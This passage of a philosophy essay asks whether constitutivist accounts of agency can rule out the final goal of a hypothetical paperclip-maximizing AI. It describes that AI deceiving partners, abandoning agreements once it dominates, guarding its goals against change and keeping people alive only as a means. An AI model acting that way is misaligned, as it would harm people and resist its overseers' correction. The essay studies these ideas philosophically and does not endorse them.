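3. Nor can she limit her interactions to certain selves, because selves come into being through action and so have no fixed boundaries beforehand.
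4. So she has to respect everyone's humanity.

Korsgaard uses "interaction" to mean acting together after deliberating together. When a teacher and a student arrange a meeting, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on the decision, and if either fails to turn up, neither has done what they set out to do. Someone could avoid having to consider other people's reasons in this way by never deliberating with anyone else. Korsgaard replies that he must at least deliberate with his own later self, because otherwise he couldn't carry out a plan. So the argument depends on step 3 to bring in other people.

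Walden compares an unfinished self to an unfinished house. Two settlers are building on open prairie with no property lines, and one suggests working together, perhaps on a duplex. The other can sensibly reply that she would rather work only on her own house, although it hardly exists yet. Walden also compares Korsgaard's reasoning to the ancient paradox of baldness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, the circle of people I deliberate with may have no sharp edge, but some people can still be clearly outside it.

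These replies work for the maximizer too. It can cooperate with its later self, which has the same goal, and refuse to cooperate with anyone whose goal is different. It doesn't need to know exactly which future machines will count as itself.

### Walden's social agency

Walden thinks Korsgaard and Velleman fail for the same reason. Each begins with something a person seems able to achieve alone, which for Korsgaard is becoming a unified cause of one's actions and for Velleman is making sense to oneself. Both bring in other people only afterwards, and so cannot show that an agent owes them anything. On Velleman's account, other people are useful for understanding oneself, but Walden says this gives an agent at most "a reason to ape respect". He proposes instead to make other people part of what it is to be an agent from the beginning.

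His argument, in outline, is this:

1. An agent must have attitudes that are about things in the world, such as beliefs and intentions.
2. A creature has such an attitude only if a fully informed interpreter could make sense of it as having that attitude.
3. So an agent must be interpretable.
4. An agent who reflects on her reasons must be sensitive to the conditions that make her actions possible, including this one.
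5. Interpretability depends on a shared practice, so an agent can be sensitive to it only by recognising the authority of other interpreters.
6. What qualifies someone as an interpreter is her general ability to reason. So to recognise her authority is to respect her as a rational being, in all her claims and not only when she is interpreting.

Walden supports step 2 with the example of Nigel, who wants to blow up Windsor Castle. His guidebook has confused the castle with Buckingham Palace, and all his preparations concern the palace. Nigel thinks he is plotting against Windsor Castle, but that isn't enough to make it true. Something about his connection with the world has to settle which building his plan is about, and other people could in principle discover what that is.

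To support step 5, Walden distinguishes two kinds of condition on what people can do. An injured hamstring may prevent a baseball player from reaching the ball, and he only needs to know that it does. But whether he is out on strikes depends on the umpire, whose authority he must recognise to really be playing baseball. Walden thinks being interpretable is more like being out than like having a bad hamstring, because it is nothing more than success in the practice of interpretation.

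Walden himself raises an objection to the last step. Suppose a man mugs Felix. The mugging is intelligible to Felix, so the mugger might seem to have respected him as an interpreter. Walden answers that Felix uses the same powers of reasoning to make sense of the mugger and to judge that mugging is wrong, and that his judgements depend on one another. So Walden thinks the mugger can't respect Felix's ability to interpret the mugging while ignoring his judgement that it is wrong.

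This last step seems unjustified. Felix needs his whole mind to interpret people, but that doesn't show that his authority extends to everything he thinks. An umpire needs general good sense to judge a pitch, and he uses the same eyes and good sense to judge a batter's haircut. The batter can still accept his authority over pitches and ignore his opinion of the haircut.

It is also unclear whose authority the maximizer must recognise. Actual interpreters can be ignorant, so Walden relies on what a fully informed one would say. The maximizer could treat what that interpreter would say as a factual question, and an easy one, since few agents are simpler to interpret than it is. Walden would object that the ideal interpreter is only an improved version of the people around us, and that even poor interpreters belong to the practice. He compares the practice to a game of make-believe, in which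 what counts as digging a grave depends on what the players would say if none of them were hot-headed or hasty. But a child who has lost interest in the other players can still predict what they would say and act accordingly. To show that prediction isn't enough, Walden needs the claim that agents must *defer* to other interpreters.

If Walden's argument succeeds, it rules out the maximizer's goal as defective, because the maximizer would have to give other people's objections some weight regardless of their effect on paperclips. The rescue planner would have to do the same for the person she would kill to save two others. But Walden leaves open how much weight objections should get. He says the mugger's reasons to carry on might decisively defeat Felix's objections, and that settling this would require a further scheme for balancing people's claims. So an agent that cared about paperclips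 and also gave everyone's objections a little weight might pass this test, and might still melt down many cars to make paperclips.

### Hegel's answer to Hegel

Walden points out that the idea that agency is social is old. Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought that a person can become conscious of herself as an individual only by recognising others as free. Hegel wrote that self-consciousness finds satisfaction only in another self-consciousness. Bradley thought that a person's true self depends on her station in society.

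Some constitutivists have recently drawn their account of agency from Hegel. On this account, the will combines the ability to step back from any desire with the particular desires that give a person something to decide about. A person wills freely when she reflects on her desires and chooses which of them to act on. Every action expresses both this freedom and the agent's understanding of it, which may be better or worse. The maximizer fits this account well so far, since it can reflect on its desire for paperclips and choose to act on it.

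The Hegelian adds that nobody can be a free agent unless other people recognise her as one. Similarly, a woman may own a robe and know the law, but she isn't a judge unless others treat her rulings as binding. Hegel also argued that recognition has to be mutual. A master can force his slave to acknowledge him, but he doesn't regard the slave as someone whose judgement counts, so the acknowledgement gives him very little.

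This partly concedes Hegel's charge against Kant. Hegel said that the bare form of a law gives no one particular duties, and the Hegelian constitutivist agrees, since she derives the content of duties from relations between people. But she denies that this content comes from outside agency. If living with others is part of being an agent, a theory of agency can draw on those relations.

How much content the Hegelian gets depends on which relations are part of agency. If agency requires only mutual recognition with somebody, the citizens of a slave-owning city can meet the requirement by recognising one another, and so could a group of paperclip maximizers. If it requires recognising *everyone* who can reason, it excludes slavery, but then the Hegelian needs an argument for "everyone", which is what Gewirth and Korsgaard were trying to provide. She could appeal instead to particular institutions,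 such as marriage and property. These come with definite duties, but only for people who live under them, so she can answer Hegel's charge for the members of a society but not for agents as such.

### Among equals

The maximizer's situation may make a difference. Suppose it lives on an island with several equally capable agents. One wants stamps, another wants to compose music, and none of them can run the island's only steel mill alone. The maximizer will make agreements with them and keep its word. It will listen to their complaints, because a partner with a grievance may stop work. It also has to treat them as agents who can bind themselves, since otherwise making agreements with them would be pointless.

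An observer might see no difference between this and respect, but the maximizer does it only to make paperclips. If it finds a way to run the mill by itself, it no longer has a reason to keep the agreement. Walden makes a similar point against Korsgaard. If an agent owes respect only to those she is deliberating with, she does nothing wrong by breaking off the deliberation as soon as she would gain from mistreating them.

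Margaret Gilbert argues that people who do something together are jointly committed to it, and that this gives each of them rights against the others. If she is right, the maximizer wrongs its partners when it quits a joint task halfway through, even if it gains by doing so. That would limit how it may pursue its goal, but only in its dealings with partners, and it would not oblige the maximizer to take on partners.

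### Alone with overwhelming power

Suppose the maximizer has built machines that do everything the others used to do. The others are still on the island, but they can't help or hurt it, so it has no further use for agreements. It would get more paperclips by melting down the instruments and the printing press.

If Gewirth's argument were sound, it would still apply. The maximizer would need freedom and well-being as much as before, and so would the others, whose rights wouldn't depend on their strength. Kornai says explicitly that the bound would hold for a single dominant agent. This is an advantage over any argument from mutual benefit, but it depends entirely on the step from needing freedom and well-being to having a right to them.

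The Hegelian can say that the maximizer is now in the position of Hegel's master, surrounded by agents whose recognition is worth nothing to it. But the master was dissatisfied because he wanted recognition, and the maximizer doesn't. To criticise it, the Hegelian would have to say that without recognition it is no longer an agent at all, so its goal is ruled out as impossible in these circumstances. That is hard to believe, because the maximizer still compares plans, chooses one and can explain the choice. Similarly, if a plague killed everyone but one woman, she would still be acting when she planted potatoes for food.

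### Formed by others and bound to others

A defender of social agency can reply that the woman still depends on what she learned from others. They taught her to speak, to plan and to ask for reasons, and she could never have become an agent without them. The same might be true of the maximizer. A system trained on human language would have learned from human beings what a reason is, and what "promise", "steel" and "paperclip" mean. Its thoughts would depend on a society for their content, even if it had never been a member of one.

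But an agent can be formed by a society without being bound to it afterwards. A woman who learned chess from her father may owe him her whole understanding of the game, but that gives her no reason to let him win. Similarly, a system that learned the word "promise" from human beings may have to use the word as they do in order to mean what they mean. It can do so without keeping its promises, as a swindler does when he uses the word correctly to deceive people.

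Training on human language might also give a system some human concerns, and then it wouldn't be a maximizer. But those concerns would result from its particular training, and they wouldn't show that an agent with the same training and a different final goal had violated any standard of agency.

Dependence on others binds the maximizer only if it continues. In Walden's argument it does, because an agent's attitudes depend on how people could interpret it now, and not just on how it learned to think. But if it is enough that a fully informed interpreter *could* make sense of the maximizer, no such interpreter needs to exist, and the maximizer remains an agent after everyone else is dead. If there must be actual interpreters, it has a reason to keep some alive, and if their recognition counts only when they are free, it has a reason to leave them free. A small community of free people would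 then be enough, and the maximizer would look after them as a means to its own goal.

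## Tiffany's dilemma between thin and thick agency

Constitutivists who try to derive concern for other people usually enrich their account of agency, for example with a need for recognition or a duty to defer to other interpreters. The more the account includes, the easier it is to imagine a capable being who doesn't fit it and doesn't mind. David Enoch's 2006 objection to constitutivism centers on such a being, the shmagent. Evan Tiffany later turned the objection into an argument about content.

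### What Enoch grants

*Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) quotes the reply to Korsgaard that Enoch writes for his shmagent. The shmagent grants that it may not count as an agent unless it tries to constitute itself, but asks why it should be an agent, since it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

Enoch compares agency to chess. Suppose a woman is playing in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the best move, but she should leave. The standards of chess give her a reason to advance the rook only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the standards of agency work the same way, so the constitutivist has shown only that if someone has a reason to be an agent, she has a reason to do what agency requires. The constitutivist can't derive the reason to be an agent from agency itself, so she hasn't explained where all reasons come from.

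Silverstein (2015) points out in *The Shmagency Question* that Enoch's objection grants constitutivists a great deal. Enoch accepts their accounts of agency for the sake of argument, and accepts that norms follow from them. He would let a constitutivist conclude that no agent may care only about paperclips, and then ask why a paperclip maximizer should be an agent. His objection mainly concerns the authority of those norms, so the emptiness objection could be sound even if his failed.

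In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch argues that norms constitutive of action could be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. He also considers how far his challenge depends on the details of each constitutivist's view. Leffler notes that the paper discusses whether constitutivists' proposed aims are plausible, but thinks that question has little to do with shmagency. The question does bear on the content of norms, though. If it isn't plausible that everyone who acts aims at self-understanding, for instance, no norm for all agents follows from that aim, whatever authority such a norm would have had.

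### Asking from inside

Ferrero replies to Enoch that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable for two reasons. First, it has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, because people exercise it whenever they do anything else on purpose, including playing chess or walking away from the board. Second, people still exercise their agency when they put their jobs and hobbies on hold to consider whether any of them are worthwhile.

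The other ground is that agency is closed under reflection. A person can step outside chess to ask whether she has a reason to play, but if she asks whether she has a reason to be an agent, she is already looking for reasons, as agents do. A shmagent who really argued with a constitutivist would therefore be an agent. If it only repeated the words of an argument, Ferrero thinks it would be no more of a threat than a parrot that had learned them.

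People can still stop being agents, for instance by taking a sleeping pill. But a woman who decides to take one is acting for a reason until it works. Enoch also suggested that someone might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero answers that a person can do this in chess, by moving the pieces while only pretending to play. But pretending is itself something she does on purpose, so she can't merely pretend to be an agent.

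Enoch responds that the shmagent's predicament doesn't matter. If a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that nobody should write papers, she may be a hypocrite, but people who write papers still have to answer her argument. He adds that "you can't help doing this" is no better than "you do this" as grounds for "you should do this". As Leffler explains, Ferrero can accept this last point because he uses inescapability only to block a question from outside agency. A constitutivist may use something else to explain why the norms have authority.

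Silverstein doesn't think agency is inescapable in any useful sense. He can leave his office only by first doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. He says instead that only a being who can reason about what to do has reasons to do anything. If the shmagent can't, asking what reasons it has makes no more sense than asking the same of a rock. If it can, it is an agent, and the norms of agency determine the answer to its question. Those norms may even give it reason to stop being an agent for a while. For example, if agency aims at pleasure, an agent might do better to stop deliberating, since people who think hard about pleasure often get less of it.

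Hille Paakkunainen argues that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. Facts about the surfaces of some objects can explain why those objects are red without appealing to any further red thing. Facts about agency might likewise explain why agents have reasons, without any prior reason to be an agent. The constitutivist still has to explain how agency gives rise to reasons, but she already had to do that before Enoch raised his objection.

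These replies may be enough to answer Enoch, but they do little to show that agency has much content. Ferrero leaves the derivation of norms aside. By "agency" he means the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to what one takes to be reasons, and to ask others for reasons and give them. The maximizer has this capacity by description, so it is an agent in the sense in which Ferrero argues that agency is inescapable, and its only final goal is still paperclips.

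### Tiffany's argument

Tiffany accepts Ferrero's point that a shmagent defeats itself if it asks its question from outside agency. But he thinks that the agency nobody can opt out of is too thin for a constitutivist's purposes. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To show that a norm binds everyone who acts, a constitutivist must show that it follows from agency and that nobody can opt out of agency, and she must mean the same thing by "agency" both times.
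2. The kind of agency that nobody can opt out of is minimal.
3. Minimal agency yields no substantive norms.
4. So the constitutivist can't show that any substantive norm binds everyone who acts.

The mistake Tiffany has in mind is easy to make. A tailor might argue that everyone has to iron, because everyone needs clothes and clothes need ironing. Everyone does need clothes of some kind, but only some clothes need ironing, so a man who wears jumpers doesn't have to iron.

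Premise 1 is hard to deny, since it only rules out equivocation. But it allows a constitutivist to begin with a thin definition and prove that more follows from it. For example, a triangle is defined as a figure with three straight sides, and we can prove from Euclid's axioms that its angles add up to two right angles without switching to a richer definition.

Ferrero's argument supports premise 2 by giving a reason to think that inescapable agency is thin. The only parts of agency that a person can't avoid by questioning it are those that the questioning itself involves. These seem to be the abilities to understand reasons, weigh them and respond to those that others give. A constitutivist who thinks that questioning agency also involves respect for everyone who can reason has to explain why.

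Premise 3 is the most demanding because it covers everything that *follows* from minimal agency, not just what the definition mentions. Taken strictly, it is too strong. According to Leffler, Tiffany allows that constitutivism may be true of some very weak norms, and the instrumental principle might be one of them. The emptiness objection requires only that no norm strong enough to exclude a final goal follows from minimal agency. The relabelling argument establishes this for norms that concern only the coherence of preferences. But constitutivists also derive norms from what it is to have reasons or to be one agent among others, so a critic has to examine those derivations too.

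### Thin and thick unity

Korsgaard's standard of unity illustrates the dilemma. In a thin sense, unity requires only a principle that also covers other occasions, and the maximizer has one. Perhaps nobody who acts can avoid having such a principle, since a resolution never to act on principle would itself be one.

In a thicker sense, unity requires living by the moral law, as a citizen of a community of all rational beings. This would exclude the maximizer's goal, but the maximizer can act without being such a citizen. It orders steel, changes its plans when an engineer finds a mistake in them, and explains to the engineer why. A constitutivist who shows that thin unity is unavoidable and that thick unity excludes the goal hasn't shown that anything unavoidable excludes the goal.

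Korsgaard relies on her further arguments about humanity and public reasons to connect the two senses, rather than assuming the connection. If those arguments worked, anyone with thin unity would be committed to the thicker kind, and her case would resemble the proof about triangles. Tiffany's argument counts against her only if they fail, so a critic has to examine them. The argument from humanity does seem to fail in the way Tiffany describes, because it needs a stronger sense of valuing one's humanity than its premises support.

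### Whether there is a thinner kind of agency

Leffler thinks Tiffany's second premise begs the question, because it assumes that there is a thinner kind of agency that is still relevant, and constitutivists deny this. Korsgaard and other constitutivists offer theories of what agency *is*. If one of these theories is true, anyone who acts for reasons has all the constitutive features, so there is no separate kind of agent who merely acts for reasons. A constitutivist might allow that animals are agents of some sort, but say that they differ so much from people that they needn't have the same commitments.

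A constitutivist can say that Tiffany counts one thing twice, like someone who thinks that the clear liquid in rivers is one thing and H₂O another. People could recognise water as that clear liquid long before they knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, the thin description picks out agents, and the constitutivist's theory describes what those agents are like.

So a critic can't infer from two descriptions that there are two kinds of agency, but the constitutivist can't assume that there is only one. Chemists could support their claim about water by breaking it down into hydrogen and oxygen. The constitutivist's evidence that everyone who acts for reasons has the further features consists of her arguments. If a critic finds a gap in those arguments, the constitutivist can't close it by insisting that there is only one kind of agency.

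There is also some independent reason to think that agency comes in more than one kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, beings incapable of intentional action still seem able to show genuine agency. A spider repairing its web might be an example. This agency is thinner than the kind Korsgaard has in mind, but a constitutivist can set spiders aside because they don't ask for reasons. Tiffany needs a being that reasons about what to do at least as well as people do but lacks the further features.

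### One derivation at a time

Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, observes that a charge of equivocation also has a limit, since it applies only to individual arguments. Walden compares this to whack-a-mole, because even if Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas all shift between a thin and a thick conception of agency, somebody may still come up with a better argument.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks that actions may be like games as Ludwig Wittgenstein described them. Chess, patience and catch resemble one another in various ways, but no interesting feature is common to all games. If the same is true of actions, no interesting norm follows from the bare fact that somebody acts, and any search for such a norm will fail.

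Millgram's main evidence is that every interesting feature anyone has proposed as common to all actions turns out to have exceptions. Walden doesn't think this is enough, because philosophers may not have found the right feature yet. Millgram also can't easily treat the failures as a sample and generalise from them, because generalising works when the members of a class are fairly uniform, and he claims that actions aren't. We can be more confident that games have no such common feature, since people invented them and they are unlikely to have a hidden nature.

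Millgram also compares actions with computer programs. Programmers had to invent the practice of dividing a program into self-contained parts, and it would be silly to argue about whether every program must, metaphysically, have this structure. He suggests that ways of organising action are likewise solutions to design problems, which people can improve on. On this view, Korsgaard's kind of unity might be an excellent design for a human life, but a being with another design wouldn't be defective for lacking it. Walden draws the more moderate conclusion that people will keep contesting what agency is, much as they contest what art is, but he agrees that this undermines traditional constitutivism.

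The history of geometry suggests a different way to get a general result. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. Each failure left open the possibility that the next attempt would succeed, until nineteenth-century mathematicians described geometries in which the other axioms hold and the postulate doesn't. A critic of constitutivism could similarly look for a being that has everything needed for deliberating and having reasons, but lacks the features from which constitutivists derive their norms.

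### Martians and Saturnians

Leffler describes two such beings to repair Enoch's objection. He grants Korsgaard's theory of agency to avoid begging the question, then imagines Martians, who do what they do because of their beliefs and desires. They have no maxims to universalise, and the categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology. His Saturnians are moved by "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and push them to behave in certain ways. Neither Martians nor Saturnians are agents by Korsgaard's standards, but both are intelligent and well informed, can reflect on what they do, and could take part in the ordinary practice of asking people to explain themselves.

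Suppose a thirsty Martian is considering whether to cross a desert to reach a spring. It counts its thirst in favour of going and the heat against, and gives the thirst more weight. It also remembers that the spring is sometimes dry. After weighing all this, it decides to go and sets off. These facts seem to do everything that reasons do for people. They favour or oppose an option, have different weights, combine into an overall verdict and affect what the Martian does. We could call them "shmeasons" instead, but Leffler replies that the new name would not change their role or force.

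Ferrero's reply doesn't work against the Martians. He argued that an agent can't question her agency without exercising it, but the Martians were never agents in Korsgaard's sense, so they can ask whether to become agents without undermining themselves. Leffler (2024) calls this "modal escapability" in *Rationality, Shmationality*. Even if no existing agent can stop being one, it is enough that a being could have reasons without ever having been an agent in this sense.

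Leffler argues that a good theory of reasons should explain everyone's reasons in the same way. Korsgaard explains reasons by a feature that the Martians lack, so she can't explain the Martians' reasons. If something else explains theirs, it probably explains ours too. He concludes that her kind of constitutivism is likely to be false even about human beings.

A constitutivist will answer that the Martians are impossible. Silverstein says that if a feature is constitutive of agency, something without it wouldn't be much like an agent, just as a game without pieces or a board wouldn't be much like chess. On Korsgaard's theory, a Martian's thirst and its dislike of heat would push it one way or the other, and no agent would be crossing the desert. When Leffler says that the Martian deliberates, he seems to assume that Korsgaard is wrong, which is close to what he accused Tiffany of doing.

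Leffler chose the Martians' psychology because many philosophers think that beliefs and desires explain what people do. If they are right, people have the same kind of psychology as the Martians, and it would take a long argument to show that such a being can't deliberate. Still, the Martian example doesn't settle the matter as the new geometries did. Mathematicians could prove that the new geometries are consistent if Euclid's is, but nobody has a comparable proof that a Martian is possible.

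Korsgaard could instead accept the Martian as an agent. If it counts today's heat as a reason against crossing, and would count tomorrow's heat the same way unless something had changed, then it has a general policy, whether or not it thinks of that policy as a maxim, and so it has unity in the thin sense. But a Martian that wants only paperclips also has thin unity. To exclude that Martian's goal, Korsgaard has to require the thicker kind of unity and then explain what the Martian is doing when it appears to weigh facts and reach a decision.

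This is Tiffany's dilemma without the assumption Leffler objected to, that there is a thin kind of agency. Leffler only has to describe the Martian and can let the constitutivist decide whether to call it an agent.

In the 2024 paper, Leffler extends the objection to constitutivist accounts of coherence norms, such as the instrumental principle. If he is right, agency may not explain even the weak norms that Tiffany was willing to allow. A convincing counterexample is harder to find here, because a being that regularly failed to take the means to its ends would hardly seem to be deliberating. The maximizer is not a counterexample, since it always takes the means it believes necessary.

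### What follows from calling them non-agents

Some constitutivists might reply that the Martians aren't agents. Human beings can't turn into Martians, so human agency would remain inescapable for them. Leffler allows that this may be true, but it doesn't answer his point about explanation. The reply also limits the norms to human beings, or beings like them, and so gives up the claim that the norms would bind any being that acts for reasons.

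Alternatively, a constitutivist could say that the Martians have reasons of a different sort. Korsgaard thinks that animals act on instincts and people on universal principles, and perhaps the Martians act on something else. Leffler finds this disingenuous. It makes sense to distinguish a person's reasons from a squirrel's, because a squirrel can't consider whether a fact really favours burying a nut. But the Martians can do this, and if having reasons turns out to require another ability that they lack, Leffler can add it to the description.

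Denying that the maximizer is an agent helps even less when a constitutivist wants to exclude its goal. A man who claims that all swans are white can save his claim from a black swan by saying that black birds aren't swans, but there will be just as many black birds on the lake. In the same way, a constitutivist who says that the maximizer isn't an agent can exclude its goal as impossible for agents, but the maximizer will still melt down cars and give its reasons for doing so.

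By declaring the maximizer a non-agent, Tiffany also gives up her grounds for criticising it, because only agents can violate the standards of agency. If it counted as an agent, a constitutivist might at least show that it mustn't lie to the steel mill. People could still have reasons to stop a non-agent, as they have reasons to stop a flood, but its conduct wouldn't be defective.

Tiffany could avoid this by widening her account until the Martians, the Saturnians and the maximizer are all agents. Ferrero calls a wider activity that includes both agency and shmagency "uberagency". But a standard for everyone in the wider class must come from something they all share. They share the ability to weigh facts and decide, but not a concern for humanity or a love of difficulty, so widening her account takes her back to thin agency.

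The constitutivist would benefit from an argument that nothing could weigh facts and reach a decision without the richer feature. The Martians would then be impossible, and so would the maximizer if it lacked that feature. She could also state her result without the word "agent", as the claim that anything able to consider whether to melt down a car must care about more than paperclips.

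## Whether one paperclip maximizer could meet every standard

Critics often answer claims of this kind by describing someone who weighs facts and reaches decisions as well as anyone but cares only about something pointless or horrible, and two of the best-known examples are human beings.

### Coherent eccentrics

In a 1999 reply to Korsgaard, the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. This Caligula would pardon a prisoner today if that let him torture ten tomorrow, so he isn't acting on violent whims. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites Gibbard against the Kantian idea that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting thereby becomes ethical. Street, who also discusses this Caligula, asks only that a person's values be coherent with one another, so by her standard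 he makes no mistake.

Parfit imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference to argue for the opposite conclusion, that some preferences are irrational in themselves. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about either. But when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

In a 2009 paper, Street defended the man's rationality by working out what his life would be like. She calls one version of him Hortense. To save a little money, Hortense books a painful operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She also has to plan for her Tuesday self knowing every detail of this plan. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". Hortense could avoid the trouble by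 paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would behave like everybody else.

Petersen thinks Hortense changes her final goals twice a week rather than having one odd final goal. If so, she isn't a good planner, because a good planner tries to keep her later self from abandoning her goals. But Street describes a coherent version of the man. Suppose a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a psychological change every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but minds it no more than the Buddha would. He goes to the hospital without resisting, and he could tell from his calmness, without a calendar, that it was Tuesday. Petersen agrees that this man is coherent, but says that we now see him as someone who always avoids the distress that pain normally causes.

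When Street filled in the details, one version of the eccentric turned out to be incoherent and the other to want something ordinary. A constitutivist might hope for the same result with the paperclip maximizer. But Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, points out that Hortense's case is complicated by a fundamental change of preferences at midnight. The maximizer wants paperclips every day, so its earlier and later selves do not conflict.

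### From a description to an agent

Critics who use these examples infer that if we can coherently describe an agent who has a goal, no formal standard rules that goal out. This inference can fail in two ways.

A short description can hide a contradiction. No man in a village can shave all and only the men there who don't shave themselves, although the description sounds possible, because he would shave himself if and only if he didn't. Hortense's indifference to Tuesdays also sounded harmless until Street described how she would have to live.

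The inference can also fail when the agent is possible, because a possible agent can still be defective. Gibbard stipulates that his Caligula is coherent, but it doesn't follow that Caligula values his own agency as he should, or that he owes nothing to the people he tortures. A critic has to show that Caligula meets those standards too, or that they don't bind him.

Constitutivists can extend the point about hidden contradictions by arguing that the descriptions leave out most of the agent's psychology. We are told that Caligula wants suffering, but we imagine a man who also gets hungry, remembers his sisters and is sometimes bored. Perhaps he seems to be an agent only because of these unmentioned traits. If we removed them and left only the desire for suffering, it isn't obvious that we would still be imagining an agent.

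This reply is fairly convincing about human eccentrics, since a real man with Caligula's goal would have many other concerns that the goal had to outweigh. It is less convincing about the maximizer, whose description already includes accurate beliefs, long-term plans, knowledge of itself and the ability to give and ask for reasons. If something is still missing, the constitutivist can say what it is, and we can add it and see whether the maximizer then has to care about anything else, as we did with the drive towards self-understanding.

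The reply also applies to the rescue planner. If nobody so single-minded could be an agent, then neither could she, so the objection is to single-mindedness rather than to paperclips. But a detailed description doesn't prove that something is possible, as the case of Leffler's Martians showed, because it could contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

### The standards side by side

The table shows how the maximizer fares under each standard. Where a standard doesn't rule out the maximizer's goal, the last two columns give the kind of exclusion constitutivists might still hope for and the premise they would need.

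| Standard | Does the maximizer meet it? | How its goal would be excluded | Premise that does the excluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent preferences and taking the means to one's ends | Yes | It isn't | None is available, since relabelling leaves the standard unchanged |
| Kant's universal law | Its final goal passes, but some of its lies fail | Limited in pursuit; defective only with the added premise | Agents must value the freedom to adopt new ends for its own sake |
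| Unity (Korsgaard) | Yes, if unity means acting on one lasting principle | Defective | A unified agent must live by the moral law |
| Valuing one's own agency (Korsgaard) | Yes, if it may value its agency as a means | Defective | Agents must value their agency for its own sake |
| Intelligibility (Velleman) | Yes, once it has a drive towards self-understanding | Impossible | Only a being that wants to live among other persons has reasons |
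| Ideal agency (Smith) | No | Defective, as a sole final goal | Agents' capacities are secure only if agents care about one another's for their own sake |
| Overcoming resistance (Katsafanas) | No | Impossible | All action comes from drives that seek resistance |
| Respect for rights (Gewirth) | Its final goal passes, but many ways of getting metal don't | Limited in pursuit | Needing something in order to act gives an agent a right to it |
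| Deference to other interpreters (Walden) | No, if it only predicts what they would say | Defective | Other people's authority as interpreters extends to all their judgements |
| Mutual recognition (Hegelian constitutivists) | Only while it has a use for other agents | Impossible when it doesn't | Nothing is an agent unless free beings recognise it as one |

The premises that would make the goal impossible are all claims that every agent needs something, whether company, difficulty or recognition. Humans have these needs to some extent, which may be why the premises seem plausible. The premises that would make the goal defective mostly concern what an agent ought to care about or whose judgement it ought to accept. Evidence about human psychology can't establish premises of that kind, and a machine without human needs doesn't refute them.

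### Meeting the standards together

Even if the maximizer can meet several standards separately, it may not be able to meet them all at once, so we need a single design that meets every one. We should begin with the modest readings of the standards. On these, an agent must have coherent preferences, act on one lasting principle, test its maxims by Kant's universal law, approve of its goal on reflection, and make sense to itself.

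The most obvious conflict is between unity and openness to change. On some views of autonomy, including Totschnig's, an agent must be able to revise its goals, but the maximizer is unified because its goal never changes. Both demands have some appeal. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) includes versions of both in its criteria for calling an AI a subject. The AI must be able to develop its own norms and must have an identity, in the sense of inner continuity.

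A paperclip maximizer might sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom argues that agents normally have a reason to guard their final goals, but he lists exceptions. If other agents can inspect the maximizer's goals and will trade only with those they can trust, it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, because the trade would bring it more paperclips. It might also discard a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter.

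*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a more dramatic case. A far more powerful machine captures the maximizer and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead of making paperclips. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer changes its goal. Unlike Hortense, it doesn't come into conflict with itself, because its earlier self wants the change and its later self has no reason to undo it.

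But the maximizer would make all these revisions for the sake of paperclips. Someone who demands openness probably wants an agent that would give up paperclips if it learned that something else was *better*. Häggström reports that the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent maximizer couldn't do this. Häggström answered that such a machine was never a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more basic measure of worth.

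So the maximizer can't have this stronger kind of openness, but it is hard to see how any agent could have it about *every* final goal. Petersen states the difficulty as a dilemma. If an agent revises a final goal for a reason, the standard that gave it the reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. He raises the problem again in *Machines learning values* (2020). A painter who retrains as a doctor because medicine is more worthwhile has kept her deeper goal of doing what is worthwhile. If she retrained for no reason, she would be open to change but less unified. Unless there is a way out of the dilemma, a standard that requires both unity and complete openness excludes every agent, including the rescue planner and the maximizer.

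Kant's universal law causes a different conflict. The maximizer's final goal passes the test, but if a crude false promise would get it steel, it will make one, and the maxim of that promise fails. To meet the standard in everything it does, it must sometimes settle for fewer paperclips. Suppose we build it with a scruple against such promises. When it judges the scruple by the number of paperclips it can make, it will find that the scruple reduces that number and want to remove it. It then seems unable to obey the law and also approve of its own motives.

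We can avoid this by giving the maximizer a different principle, to make as many paperclips as it can by means that pass the test. It also applies this principle to changes in its own motives. The principle forbids removing the scruple so that it can lie to the mill, because that would be part of a plan to get steel by a false promise. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win only by legal moves won't bribe the arbiter to change the rules during the game, even if the new rules would make her next move legal. The maximizer still pursues only paperclips for their own sake, and its preferences can be coherent as long as its ranking of outcomes takes into account how it got the steel.

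Self-understanding could also conflict with efficiency. Suppose someone offers the maximizer a planning program that would produce more paperclips but is too complicated for it to follow. The maximizer would understand why it installed the program, but it might not understand its later decisions. The conflict is probably mild, because the maximizer could still understand that it was following a reliable program, as a patient understands why she takes a pill without knowing the chemistry. If it lost even that understanding, the drive towards self-understanding would count against installing the program, and the maximizer would have to keep its old one.

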